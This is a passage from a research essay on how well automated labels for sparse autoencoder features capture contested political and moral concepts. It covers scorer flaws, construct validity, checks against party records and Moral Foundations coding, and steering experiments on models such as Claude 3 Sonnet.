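When a feature fails to activate on new texts, the label isn't always at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They showed 15 of a feature's activating examples to GPT-4.1-mini, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.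 Human judges who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real activating examples, and gave the same rating to 83 percent of the real activating examples.

A feature labelled "calls for violence" could therefore score highly and still be inactive on many calls for violence. Only 6 percent of the high-scoring features were this unreliable, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four fifths of the original sample because those features were rare or stopped responding when the examples were shortened.

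Another risk with abstract concepts is that a feature responds to a cue rather than to the concept. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that seemed to track reasoning by inserting suspected cue words into other texts and having a language model search for counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that such features can respond to simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning. An "extremism" feature might similarly respond to words like "regime" and "traitor", and inserting those words into a harmless film review would be a quick check.

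### Do different words ever pick out the same texts?

One reply to the worked example is that two labels rarely tie exactly. A charity appeal for refugees that avoids party politics fits "social justice advocacy", but few people would call it left-wing activism. A campaign to nationalise the railways is left-wing activism but a less obvious case of social justice. A good test would include such texts.

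Activations on additional texts can break the tie. Suppose someone adds ten refugee appeals and ten railway posts to the 100 texts, and the feature is active on the appeals but not on the railway posts. "Social justice advocacy" then matches 55 of the 60 active texts and five of the 60 inactive ones, for a score of 0.92. "Left-wing activism" matches 45 active texts and 15 inactive ones, and its score drops to 0.75.

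Activation strength can also help decide between two labels that fit the same texts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) created 80 artificial features, each with two explanations that predicted activation on the same texts but differed on which texts would activate the feature more strongly. Graded scoring identified the right explanation better than yes-or-no detection did, by 0.42. If "violent protest" and "extremist protest" cover the same reports, a researcher could check whether the feature is more active when there is more violence or when the protesters' demands are more radical.

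So the reply is correct that many apparent ties between political labels are really gaps in the test, but this doesn't show that testing can settle which evaluation a label should express. In both examples, testing could distinguish the labels because they described different things. Once a researcher has found the best description, it is easy to write a second label that covers the same texts with a different evaluation. For example, "advocacy for social justice" endorses the cause more than "advocacy in the name of social justice" does, but it is hard to think of a post that would fit only one of them.

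A better version of the reply starts from McDowell's point that the evaluation in a thick word helps determine what it covers. Suppose a feature is active on reports about armed groups that most newspapers condemn, but not on reports about wartime resistance fighters who used the same tactics. "Extremist groups" would then predict the feature's activity better than "armed groups", so the condemning label's higher score would be justified. But "armed groups that newspapers call extremist" would predict the activity just as well without endorsing the newspapers' judgement. The activations would be evidence that the subject model groups these organisations as the newspapers do, but they couldn't show that the newspapers are right.

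### Many features with the same label

The opposite problem occurs when one label fits several features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) looked at 722 SAE features from two models, which researchers had labelled by hand for an earlier project. They had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. They labelled 101 features "plural nouns", but their notes show that some of these were active mainly in algebra and others in scientific writing.

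McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The labels supplied 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits leave a reader with roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely features.

He also proves that detection scores can't reveal the problem. If two features have the same label and are active on exactly the same test texts, the scorer gets the same label and texts for both, so it gives the same answers. The right answers are also the same, so the scores must be equal. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" is therefore no evidence that the label distinguishes one feature from the other. McCann admits that the proof is simple and that two real features would rarely match so exactly. The same reasoning applies to one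 feature with two labels if the scorer gives the same answers for both.

The 82.1 percent figure probably overstates how common shared labels are in general, because the hand-labelled features weren't a random sample and many concern grammatical number. McCann expects labels written by models to overlap even more, but he didn't test this. Shared labels do occur with contested concepts. GPT-4o mini gave two of the GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia the same label, about militant groups and their activities.

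McCann's main remedy is a discrimination score. For each feature, the scorer compares pairs of texts, one that activates the feature but not a similar neighbour, and one that does the reverse. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates the label as a better fit for the text that activates the feature. If one feature is active on posts for legal abortion and its neighbour on posts against it, "the abortion debate" will score about 0.5 for either, while a label with the correct stance should score close to 1. McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each, which takes roughly 32 times as much computation as ordinary detection. He hasn't tried it with real scorers.

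His less demanding remedy, dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it, could do harm with contested concepts. If two features shared a label, an explainer could avoid the penalty by calling one "militant groups" and the other "extremist groups". Both scores would double, although the reader might learn nothing from the new labels about how the features differ.

### When the scorer shares the explainer's reading

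An activation score depends on how the scorer understands the words in the label. This hardly matters for "DNA sequences", but two scorers may understand "extremist" differently.

Suppose a feature is active on 50 reports of climate campaigners blocking roads and inactive on 50 reports of farmers doing the same, and the explainer labels it "extremist protest". A scorer that treats the campaigners as extremist but not the farmers might pick out 45 of the first set and five of the second, giving the label a score of 0.90. A scorer that applies "extremist" to anyone who blocks a road would pick out 45 of each, giving it 0.50. A scorer that treats neither group as extremist and picks out five of each would also give it 0.50.

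The feature and the label are the same in all three cases. The first score is high because the explainer and the scorer both use "extremist" to mean climate campaigners. Someone who reads "extremist" in the second way would expect the feature to be active on the farmers too, and could not tell from the 0.90 that this was wrong. The label "climate protest" would score well with all three scorers.

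The explainer and scorer are most likely to share a private reading of a word when one model does both jobs. Using different models, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* did with Qwen and Mistral, would expose some of these readings, though not the ones that both models share. When a label scores well with one model and badly with another, the word they read differently deserves a closer look. A low score can also mislead, because the scorer may not apply "extremist" as the explainer does, even if the explainer identified the right texts.

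A more specific label, such as "calls for political violence", often avoids the problem. The scorer could also explain its answer for each text. These explanations would suggest whether it relied on what the protesters did or on who they were, though its stated reasons might not be the real ones.

### High scores without reading the label

A high score should mean that the scorer used the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) checked whether a scorer could do well without a label. The paper examined 1,001 runs of fuzzing, the test with marked words, that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 GPT-2 features.

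The software that prepared these passages put more marks in the inactive ones. In active passages, it marked only the more strongly active words, about 1.9 on average. In inactive passages, it placed about 3.6 marks, matching the number of active words of any strength in a typical active passage. A simple rule that counted the marks, and was given the number in inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the labels.

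The rule had an advantage because it was given the number of marks to look for. A version that used only the marks in each run still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. The comparison was inconclusive on a much smaller set of runs for Google's Gemma.

Simulation had a similar flaw. Neuronpedia cuts many of its stored passages so that the word where the feature is most active is in the middle. A rule that predicted activity only on the middle word reached an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activity.

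Chen tested whether the scorers had used the shortcut by building new passages in which the number and position of the marks did not reveal the correct answer. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by only 0.001. This suggests that Llama had not relied on counting marks. Paulo and colleagues' finding that labels belonging to other features scored about 0.51 fits this, since a scorer that counted marks would have done well even with the wrong label. Chen found no evidence that the shortcuts had changed which features or autoencoders scored higher than others, though he warns that his test might have missed such an effect.

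He recommends reporting every score next to the best score possible without the label, and checking that the score falls sharply when the scorer receives another feature's label. The second check is too easy to pass when the concept is contested, because "extremist militant groups" would easily beat a label about cake recipes even if "extremist" added nothing. Comparing the label with a version that omits the disputed word is more informative. If "militant groups" scores just as well, the longer label's score is no evidence for "extremist".

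In Chen's data, labels by GPT-4o mini had higher simulation scores than labels by GPT-3.5 Turbo, by 0.098 on the stored passages and 0.062 on new ones, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. GPT-4o mini may have described the features' activity somewhat better, but that wouldn't show that it was right to write "militant groups" where GPT-3.5 Turbo had written "extremist militants or terrorist groups".

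### The same meaning in another language

A label such as "political leaders" suggests that the feature activates on texts about political leaders in any language. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using 300 sentences from news articles, children's reference books and travel guides, each in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without changing a word, so any difference in activation between the two versions has to come from the script.

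Karne chose features of Google's Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described the sentence's content. He then counted how often each feature was inactive on other versions of the sentence.

| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
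| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At the deeper layer, features failed to activate on Serbian sentences 30.1 percent of the time on average across the two scripts, about four times the rate for reworded English sentences. The failure rate was 1.35 times as high for the Cyrillic version as for the Latin one. One feature labelled "political leaders" was active on a sentence about the Chinese president Hu Jintao in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

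The comparison with English and Russian probably exaggerates the gap, because Karne selected features that worked in those two languages. The comparison between scripts doesn't have this problem. The results were almost the same for labels by Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, which suggests the limitation is in the features rather than in either explainer. When the expected feature is inactive, the subject model may still represent the content with another feature.

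The sentences weren't chosen for political disagreement, but if a feature labelled "extremism" responds less to Serbian than to English, a monitor that relies on it will flag more English posts even when the two groups of writers are equally extreme. An ordinary detection score based on English text wouldn't reveal this.

The same design could test political vocabulary within one language. In the United States, opponents of the estate tax often call it the "death tax". A test could use posts that make the same argument against the tax, half with each name. If a feature labelled "opposition to the estate tax" is active only on the posts with "death tax", it responds to one side's phrase rather than to the stance. Karne's results for reworded English suggest that most features would pass this test, since even at layer 16 they missed only about one sentence in seven.

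### Why experts' labels scored worse than a model's

In a study that Parkhamchuk and Payne describe on LessWrong, labels written by careful human experts got much lower detection scores than labels written by language models. This suggests that detection scores do not measure the quality of a label. The experts were interpretability researchers, who labelled features of Gemma 2 2B after testing their own prompts and steering the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a second set of labels from activating examples, using EleutherAI's labelling software, Delphi. An AI agent based on the same model wrote a third set and could run experiments first. The table gives the average scores on 27 features.

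| Who wrote the label | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% |

The human label had the best overall score for only one feature. The experts may have been wrong about some features, but individual cases suggest a problem with the scorer. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5 percent on detection. The human label mentioned "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59 percent. A careful reader using the human label would still have recognised every passage with "so far". The inactive passages are unlikely to have been full of the other two phrases, so the scorer probably struggled to apply the longer label.

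Another human label, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5 percent. That is so far below chance that the scorer must have chosen the wrong passages because of the label. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the label was accurate when they tested it by hand.

Describing a feature's role also didn't raise a label's score. An expert's label, which said that one feature anticipates a next word related to applications, scored 55 percent. Delphi's label, which described the text where the feature was active, scored 85.5 percent. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15 percent of the features they examined are best described by their effect on the output. Their agent had a steering tool to find such effects but rarely used it, since the results didn't improve its score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's.

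Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that many features have no short, clean description, which would limit the score of any label. That may be true, but it can't explain why the human labels scored so much lower than Delphi's on the same features. A simpler explanation is that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote both sets of machine labels and scored all three sets, and it may be better at applying labels written in its own style. The sample is also small, and EleutherAI reported in 2024 that labels by models and humans were similar. Rescoring the labels with a stronger model from another company would show how much of the gap remains.

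For contested concepts, an accurate label often needs the qualifications that lowered the experts' scores. One example is the feature that responds to accusations of extremism but not to extremist manifestos. The label "extremism" is short and easy to apply, and would score well against random texts. "Accusations of extremism, but not extremist writing itself" is more accurate, but a weak scorer might misapply the exception. If the inactive texts included manifestos, a scorer that could follow the longer label would rank it first. If the inactive texts were random and the scorer was weak, a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring label would tend to discard the more accurate one.

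## Checking labels against public records and human-coded text

The scorer is also a language model, so it can misapply an accurate label or interpret a word in the same idiosyncratic way as the explainer. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing a feature's activity with evidence that no language model produced. For example, they could check a label about party politics against public records of each author's party membership, and a label about fairness against posts that people have already sorted by moral content. They would still need to justify treating a party or a coder's category as a measure of the concept in the label, a problem psychologists have debated since the 1950s.

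### Construct validity

Psychologists can check a test of anxiety only against other things that anxiety ought to affect, not against anxiety itself. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of this problem. Construct validity is whether a measure captures the concept it names, and the question arises whenever no single criterion is fully adequate.

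They imagine a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. More comparisons help separate the two. If the scores also rise with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and have almost no relation to career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

Another kind of comparison, often called a known-groups test, uses groups that ought to differ. Thurstone and Chave checked their scale of attitudes towards the church by showing that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. Attendance isn't the same as a favourable attitude, but similar scores would have cast serious doubt on the scale. Cronbach and Meehl add that too perfect a split would also be suspicious. Some churchgoers presumably dislike the church and some absentees are fond of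 it, so a scale that separated the two groups perfectly would probably be measuring attendance.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a measure should agree with other methods of measuring the same trait (convergent validation) but not too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validation). One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's traits through ratings by other pupils and through a word-association test. The pupils' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the two measures of courtesy correlated at only 0.13. The pupils' general impressions of each other had probably influenced all their ratings.

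Jacobs and Wallach (2021) applied these ideas to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), which builds on their framework, discusses using past salary to measure employee quality. If women have earned less for the same work, this measure will rate them as worse employees. The framework also covers content validity, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes as whether a measure captures all the relevant aspects of a concept.

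### Three tests for a label

A feature's activity is a measurement, and its label names what that activity supposedly measures. In a convergent test of the label "extremism", people would code posts as extremist or not without seeing the feature's activity, and researchers would then check whether the feature is more active on the posts coded as extremist. In a discriminant test, the same people would code the same posts for something similar, such as anger, so that researchers could check whether the feature tracks that instead. A known-groups test would compare the feature's activity on publications by groups that advocate violence with its activity on publications by groups that have the same aims but reject violence.

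Suppose a researcher runs the convergent and discriminant tests on two features and gets these correlations (the numbers are invented).

| Feature's label | Correlation with "extremist" codes | Correlation with "angry" codes |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Angry tone | 0.45 | 0.65 |

The correlation of 0.50 with the "extremist" codes is weaker support for the first label than it appears. The first feature correlates more strongly with anger than with extremism, and the second feature correlates with extremism almost as strongly as the first does. "Angry tone" may be the better label for both.

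Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and between very different methods as evidence of validity. By that standard, agreement between two language models that label the same activating examples is mostly evidence of reliability. Agreement with human codes or a public record would be better evidence of validity because those come from a different process.

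Choosing the groups for a known-groups test can bring back the original dispute. A government's list of banned extremist organisations is public and easy to use, but it records which groups that government has condemned. If the feature matched the list perfectly, that would support the label "banned organisations", but it would support "extremism" only for people who accept the government's judgement.

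### What the party record confirms

Which party a member of the US Congress belongs to is much less disputed. Tam used party membership in the two studies that gave feature 9036 different descriptions. She trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each probe was trained on her 190,491 congressional tweets to predict the author's party from a single tweet.

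Tam measured success by AUC (also called AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers and passed 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18, it was 0.935 on tweets the probe hadn't trained on. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it answered correctly 64.4 percent of the time. Many tweets contain no clue to party, which lowers this figure, but the model's activity evidently carries more information about party than its answers do.

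The autoencoder's features retained most of that information, since a probe that used only the features had an AUC of 0.911. Tam ranked the features by how heavily this probe relied on them and read the tweets that most strongly activated the highest-ranked ones. Five of the top ten had recognisable political content. The table lists those five, followed by two others she examined.

| Feature | Description | Authors of the strongest tweets |
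|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Anti-Biden attack rhetoric | 30 of 30 Republican |
| 27699 | Republican opposition framing | 30 of 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation framing | 29 of 30 Republican |
| 19268 | Progressive legislative advocacy | 30 of 30 Democratic |
| 12677 | Social justice advocacy on abortion and guns | 28 of 30 Democratic |
| 32143 | Formal discourse | 18 of 20 Republican |
| 7612 | High-conflict rhetoric from both parties | 16 from one party, 14 from the other |

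The splits for the first five features are far too uneven to be luck. If half the tweets were Republican, thirty independent draws would all be Republican about once in a billion tries. The party record therefore confirms who writes the text that most strongly activates these features, and no explainer's values influenced that record. It also directly supports the word "Republican" in the table's "Republican opposition framing".

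An uneven party split is much weaker evidence for the rest of the descriptions. Tam picked these features because they helped to predict party, so uneven splits were likely whatever the features responded to, though not guaranteed, since feature 7612 was also in the top ten and split almost evenly. A feature can predict party without having any political content. Tam mentions that the Republican senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus", a reference to a comic holiday, every December. A feature for the word "Festivus" might well have an entirely Republican split.

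Feature 32143 is a real example of the same problem. Republicans wrote 90 percent of the tweets that activated it most strongly, while Democrats wrote 93 percent of those for the "social justice" feature. Yet the tweets for 32143 cover subjects as different as Chinese military spending, election reform and fentanyl. Tam found that they share a format of numbered points and cited statistics. Someone who looked only at party affiliation could easily have labelled this feature "Republican policy arguments".

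The party record can't show whether feature 9036 responds to "attack rhetoric" either. We would expect Republican authors whether the right label was "anti-Biden attack rhetoric", "criticism of Biden" or "Republican talking points". The split does count against "attack rhetoric" as a complete label, because members of both parties attack their opponents.

A better test would hold party constant. Comparing Republicans' tweets from before and after Joe Biden took office would help test "anti-Biden". To test "attack", coders from both parties could rate the tone of Republican tweets about Biden, and the researcher could check whether the feature is less active on those rated polite.

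These descriptions may also fail outside congressional tweets. None of the five political features activated on any of the 84 unfinished sentences that Tam gave the Instruct model, including one about abortion access. She attributes this to alignment training. Another possible reason is that the autoencoder learned its features from tweets, which are a different kind of text.

In the base version of Llama, feature 9036 was active on "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", which mentions a conservative think tank but contains no attack on anyone. This is only one prompt, but the label "conservative politics" fits it better than "anti-Biden attack rhetoric" does.

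Tam acknowledges that her probe captures whatever separates the two parties' tweets, which may not match other ideas of partisanship. She defends the probe partly by citing the effects of steering, which are a separate kind of evidence.

### Moral categories and Reddit posts

No public record shows which posts are about fairness, so researchers have to ask people to code them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used posts that coders had sorted according to Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (which covers purity and disgust). They studied 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and used GPT-5.1 to label some of the models' features.

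The team first needed a direction in each model's activity for each moral foundation. They used vignettes, which are one-sentence scenes such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini expanded an existing set to 1,325, including a control group about breaches of ordinary social norms. For fairness, the direction is

v = (average activity on fairness vignettes) − (average activity on social-norm vignettes)

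If v captures fairness, Reddit posts that people coded as about fairness should lie further along v than control posts. The vignettes and the Reddit posts have different writers and styles, so this is a good convergent test. All 35 combinations of the seven base models and five foundations passed.

The separation was modest, though. Across the foundations, the median AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Yu and colleagues reported each direction at the layer where it separated these posts best.

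The directions separated some foundations less well than others. Yu and colleagues measured how far apart the directions placed posts about different foundations, in units of the spread within each group. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the distance was 0.82 between sanctity and authority but only 0.07 between loyalty and authority. The distance between loyalty and authority was at most 0.27 in all 14 models. If a model barely separates the two, there is little reason to trust a label of "loyalty" rather than "authority".

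### How people checked GPT-5.1's labels

For four of the models, the team could use existing sparse autoencoders. At every fourth layer, they took the ten features whose directions were most similar to each foundation's. They searched 50,000 web documents for the forty texts that most strongly activated each feature, and GPT-5.1 used these texts to write a label of five to ten words. In the prompt, they told GPT-5.1 to give a neutral description first and to assign a moral foundation only if the texts strongly supported it.

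The published tables list 68 features across the four models. Of these, 32 belong to care, 28 to authority, four to fairness, four to sanctity and none to loyalty. Yu and colleagues suggest that 50,000 documents were too few to reveal the loyalty features.

Three psychology experts and two computer science students, all with expertise in the theory, reviewed every feature in the sample that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it most strongly to see whether those texts expressed the foundation. They corrected about 8 percent of cases and left out a few labels that described content that wasn't in the texts.

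The check that produced the 8 percent error rate was fairly lenient. The checkers reviewed GPT-5.1's answers rather than coding the texts from scratch, so those answers may have influenced them, as a consensus phrase influenced one of the experts who tested DECODE. They didn't review the features that GPT-5.1 had called non-moral, so the 8 percent excludes any moral features it missed. The paper also gives no figure for how often the checkers agreed with each other.

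Some of the labels that survived are hard to defend. The feature "Mentions of assistants and assistant roles/titles" is labeled authority, and "Low-calorie, nutrient-dense healthy food descriptions" is labeled care. A feature about commemorating achievements and battles, whose sample text describes a Second World War memorial, is also labeled care. Loyalty seems a better match, since GPT-5.1's instructions defined it to include patriotism and self-sacrifice. In all three cases the neutral description is plausible and only the moral category is doubtful. The prompt asked for the two separately, so a reader can accept the description and reject the category.

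Two features in the table for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B have the same layer and number as features in the table for the Instruct version, but different labels. Feature 44965, for example, concerns "extreme suffering and atrocity" in the Instruct table and children's vulnerability in the base table. Yu and colleagues describe separate autoencoders for the two models, which would almost never produce two such matches by chance. Either the tables contain a mistake, or one autoencoder was used for both models and the checkers accepted two quite different labels for the same feature.

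### Steering as the main evidence

Yu and colleagues treat the labels as readable summaries and rely mainly on steering to show that the features have moral content. They steered each model by pushing its activity along a moral foundation's direction, then had it answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, in which people rate their agreement with moral statements. Pushing towards care, for example, should raise the care score, and pushing away should lower it. Scores moved as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering with the ten closest features combined had a larger effect than steering with the foundation's own direction in 17 of 20 combinations.

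The researchers tried every layer and kept the one with the strongest steady response in the right direction, so 68 of 70 means a suitable layer nearly always existed. The results cover only the matching score. If pushing towards care raised the fairness and loyalty scores just as much, the direction might represent moral concern in general. Because ten features moved together, the experiment can't confirm any single feature's label.

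The questionnaire comes from the same theory as the vignettes, so it isn't an independent check on the theory's categories. The team therefore tried two outside measures while pushing models away from authority and towards care. One was a separate questionnaire about values such as benevolence and tradition, where 64 of 84 results went in the predicted direction. However, two of the six scores for each model largely combine the other four, so the 84 results aren't all independent.

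The other measure was a single question about political views. The models should have become more liberal on it, but only 4 of 14 did. Yu and colleagues point out that a single question is a noisy measure and that later training may stop models from declaring a political position. Even so, this result doesn't support their claim in the main text that steering reliably changes political ideology.

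### When the categories are in dispute

Human codes for "sanctity" are independent of a language model's reading of the word, but they still rely on Moral Foundations Theory, which supplied the category and which psychologists dispute. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, for example, argue that moral judgements are based largely on perceived harm to other people.

One feature in the published tables concerns "modern problems such as health degradation", and its sample text says that chemicals poison our bodies. GPT-5.1 assigned it to sanctity, and the checkers accepted that. It assigned another feature, partly about the health effects of environmental exposures, to care. A harm theorist could say both features are about harm. The checkers were applying the theory's standard definitions, so they could correct a misused category but had no reason to question whether the category was needed.

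The selection of Reddit posts also favours the theory. Yu and colleagues kept only posts to which coders had confidently given a single label. This makes the test cleaner, but it excludes posts coded as both care and sanctity, which a harm theorist would want to examine. Without such posts, the foundations will look more distinct than they are in ordinary writing.

Even people who accept the theory disagree about fairness. A recent revision of the theory divides fairness into equality and proportionality, which are close to the socialist and liberal descriptions of social justice that Gallie found in popular use. The questionnaire measures the two separately, but Yu and colleagues averaged them. Passing these tests as "fairness" would therefore not establish whether a feature responds to demands for equal shares, deserved shares, or both. If it responds to only one, the label lacks content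 validity.

Cronbach and Meehl anticipated this kind of problem. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. They conclude that anyone who rejects the theory behind a test can't accept its validation either, and would have to validate the test again.

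Yu and colleagues take two different positions on the dispute. In the main text, they say the separation between foundations gives "computational support" to theories with several moral dimensions over harm-based ones. In an appendix, they say the results do not directly test Moral Foundations Theory as an account of human moral thinking, and that it is unclear how the results would map onto a harm-based theory.

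The more cautious position is right. A harm theorist can accept that people use different words for disloyalty and disgust, and that models represent those words differently. A model could probably separate soup recipes from cake recipes too, but this wouldn't show that cooking has two irreducible foundations. The models' groupings also don't match the theory very well. The theory groups fairness with care, but fairness was closer to authority in 12 of the 14 models.

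A fairer test would have people code the same posts twice, once for moral foundation and once for how much harm they see. If a feature labelled "sanctity" is more active on posts about impurity than on other posts with the same harm ratings, harm alone doesn't fully describe the feature. If it is equally active on both, the label "sanctity" adds nothing to "harm". Coders might still disagree within either scheme, and the result would apply to the model's features, not to the nature of morality.

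In the meantime, a label can include the name of the coding scheme it is based on. The label "posts that coders using Moral Foundations Theory assign to sanctity" is clumsy, but a harm theorist could check and accept it without accepting the theory.

People can sometimes come to trust a measure more than the crude criterion they first used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people could at first check only against their sense of touch. People came to trust it more than touch because it gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points for the same material. A feature might likewise track some kinds of text more consistently than human coders do. But it is hard to think of a result, comparable to a constant melting point, that could settle whether supporters of equality or supporters of proportionality are right about fairness.

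## Whether a label predicts what a feature does

Party records and human coding can show which texts a feature responds to, but not how it affects the subject model's output. People who use labels for auditing or steering care most about that effect.

### Why activating text isn't enough

A feature's direction d determines what the feature adds to the model's activity, but the effect on the output depends on the model's later layers. Activating examples contain no information about those layers.

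*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but raising it makes the model more likely to write about war. The feature seems to help produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which would explain both facts. But someone who read only the label "business competition" wouldn't expect raising the feature to produce the word "war".

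Steering tests a feature's effect directly. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces the model's activity x with

x′ = x + αd

and compares what the model writes with what it writes when α is zero. A positive α raises the feature and a negative one lowers it. If "opposition to a wealth tax" describes a feature's role, raising the feature should make the model argue against the tax more often. It helps to write down the prediction beforehand, because almost any change in the text can be made to fit a vague label afterwards.

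### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early test of such labels. The researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology from an autoencoder with 34 million features, and steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each one while it answered multiple-choice questions. Steering factors between −5 and 5 barely lowered its general-knowledge scores, so they looked for changes in bias and political answers within that range.

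The table shows how some political answers changed as the steering factor rose. The figures appear to be percentage points.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Up 50 | Up 21.6 |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Down 47 | Down from 25% to nearly 0% |
| Political neutrality and independence | Up from 32% to 50% | Up 24 |
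| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | Not given | Changed by 3.9 |

The pro-life and left-wing features did roughly what their labels suggest. Steering the left-wing feature also provided information missing from its label. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives the full label, which refers to "mentions of" left-wing politics. This describes a topic that conservatives also mention, but raising the feature moved the model's answers toward one political side.

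Surprisingly, the pro-life feature changed answers on immigration far more than the immigration feature did. This may be because the immigration label names only a topic. People discuss the claim that immigrants take jobs both to defend it and to rebut it, so a feature for the topic might not favour either side.

The pro-life feature's effect on immigration doesn't necessarily mean its label is wrong, either. Durmus et al. also used ordinary instructions to tell the model its views on abortion. It chose anti-immigration answers 16 percent of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51 percent of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. Claude may have learned that people who oppose abortion often want less immigration. However, more strongly worded instructions for and against abortion rights produced a gap of only about 8 points.

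The result for "political neutrality" depends on the definition of neutrality, which the label doesn't specify and the experiment can't determine. If neutrality means choosing each side equally often, the feature made Claude neutral on abortion. If Claude's usual answers were already neutral, the feature moved it to the right on both issues.

The label "Gender bias awareness" was more misleading. Raising this feature increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent, although a reader might expect it to reduce bias. Anthropic attributes this to automated labels, which describe the topic of the texts where a feature is active but not the direction of its effect. A feature labelled with a word like "discrimination" may affect discrimination in the output without reliably increasing or reducing it.

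Anthropic also suggests that the steered model may have overemphasized gender, and an example in the appendix supports this. Asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the feature raised to 5, it used only "she", then added that most nurses have historically been women but that many are men. That output shows awareness of gender bias, but a multiple-choice test would probably pick up only the stereotype.

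These results come from 29 hand-picked features, and Anthropic estimated each answer rate from only ten samples per question. The smaller differences could be partly noise.

### Describing features by their effects

If labels fail to predict effects because explainers see only activating text, an obvious remedy is to show explainers the effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The cheaper one, VocabProj, multiplies a feature's direction by the table of weights that the model uses to choose its next token:

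w = W_U · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model applies just before its output. The result, w, has one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens that the feature promotes most have the highest numbers. The other method, TokenChange, raises the feature's activation while the model reads random passages and records which tokens become more or less likely. In both cases, GPT-4o mini then turns the list of tokens into a description.

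To test a description, Gur-Arieh and colleagues generated three sets of texts, one while raising the feature and two while raising random other features. A judge model read the description and tried to pick the matching set, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 2B features, the judge succeeded about 49 percent of the time with ordinary labels and 57 percent with VocabProj descriptions. Ordinary labels were usually better at predicting which texts would activate a feature. Combining both kinds of evidence gave the best results overall, and raised the judge's success rate for this group to about 66 percent.

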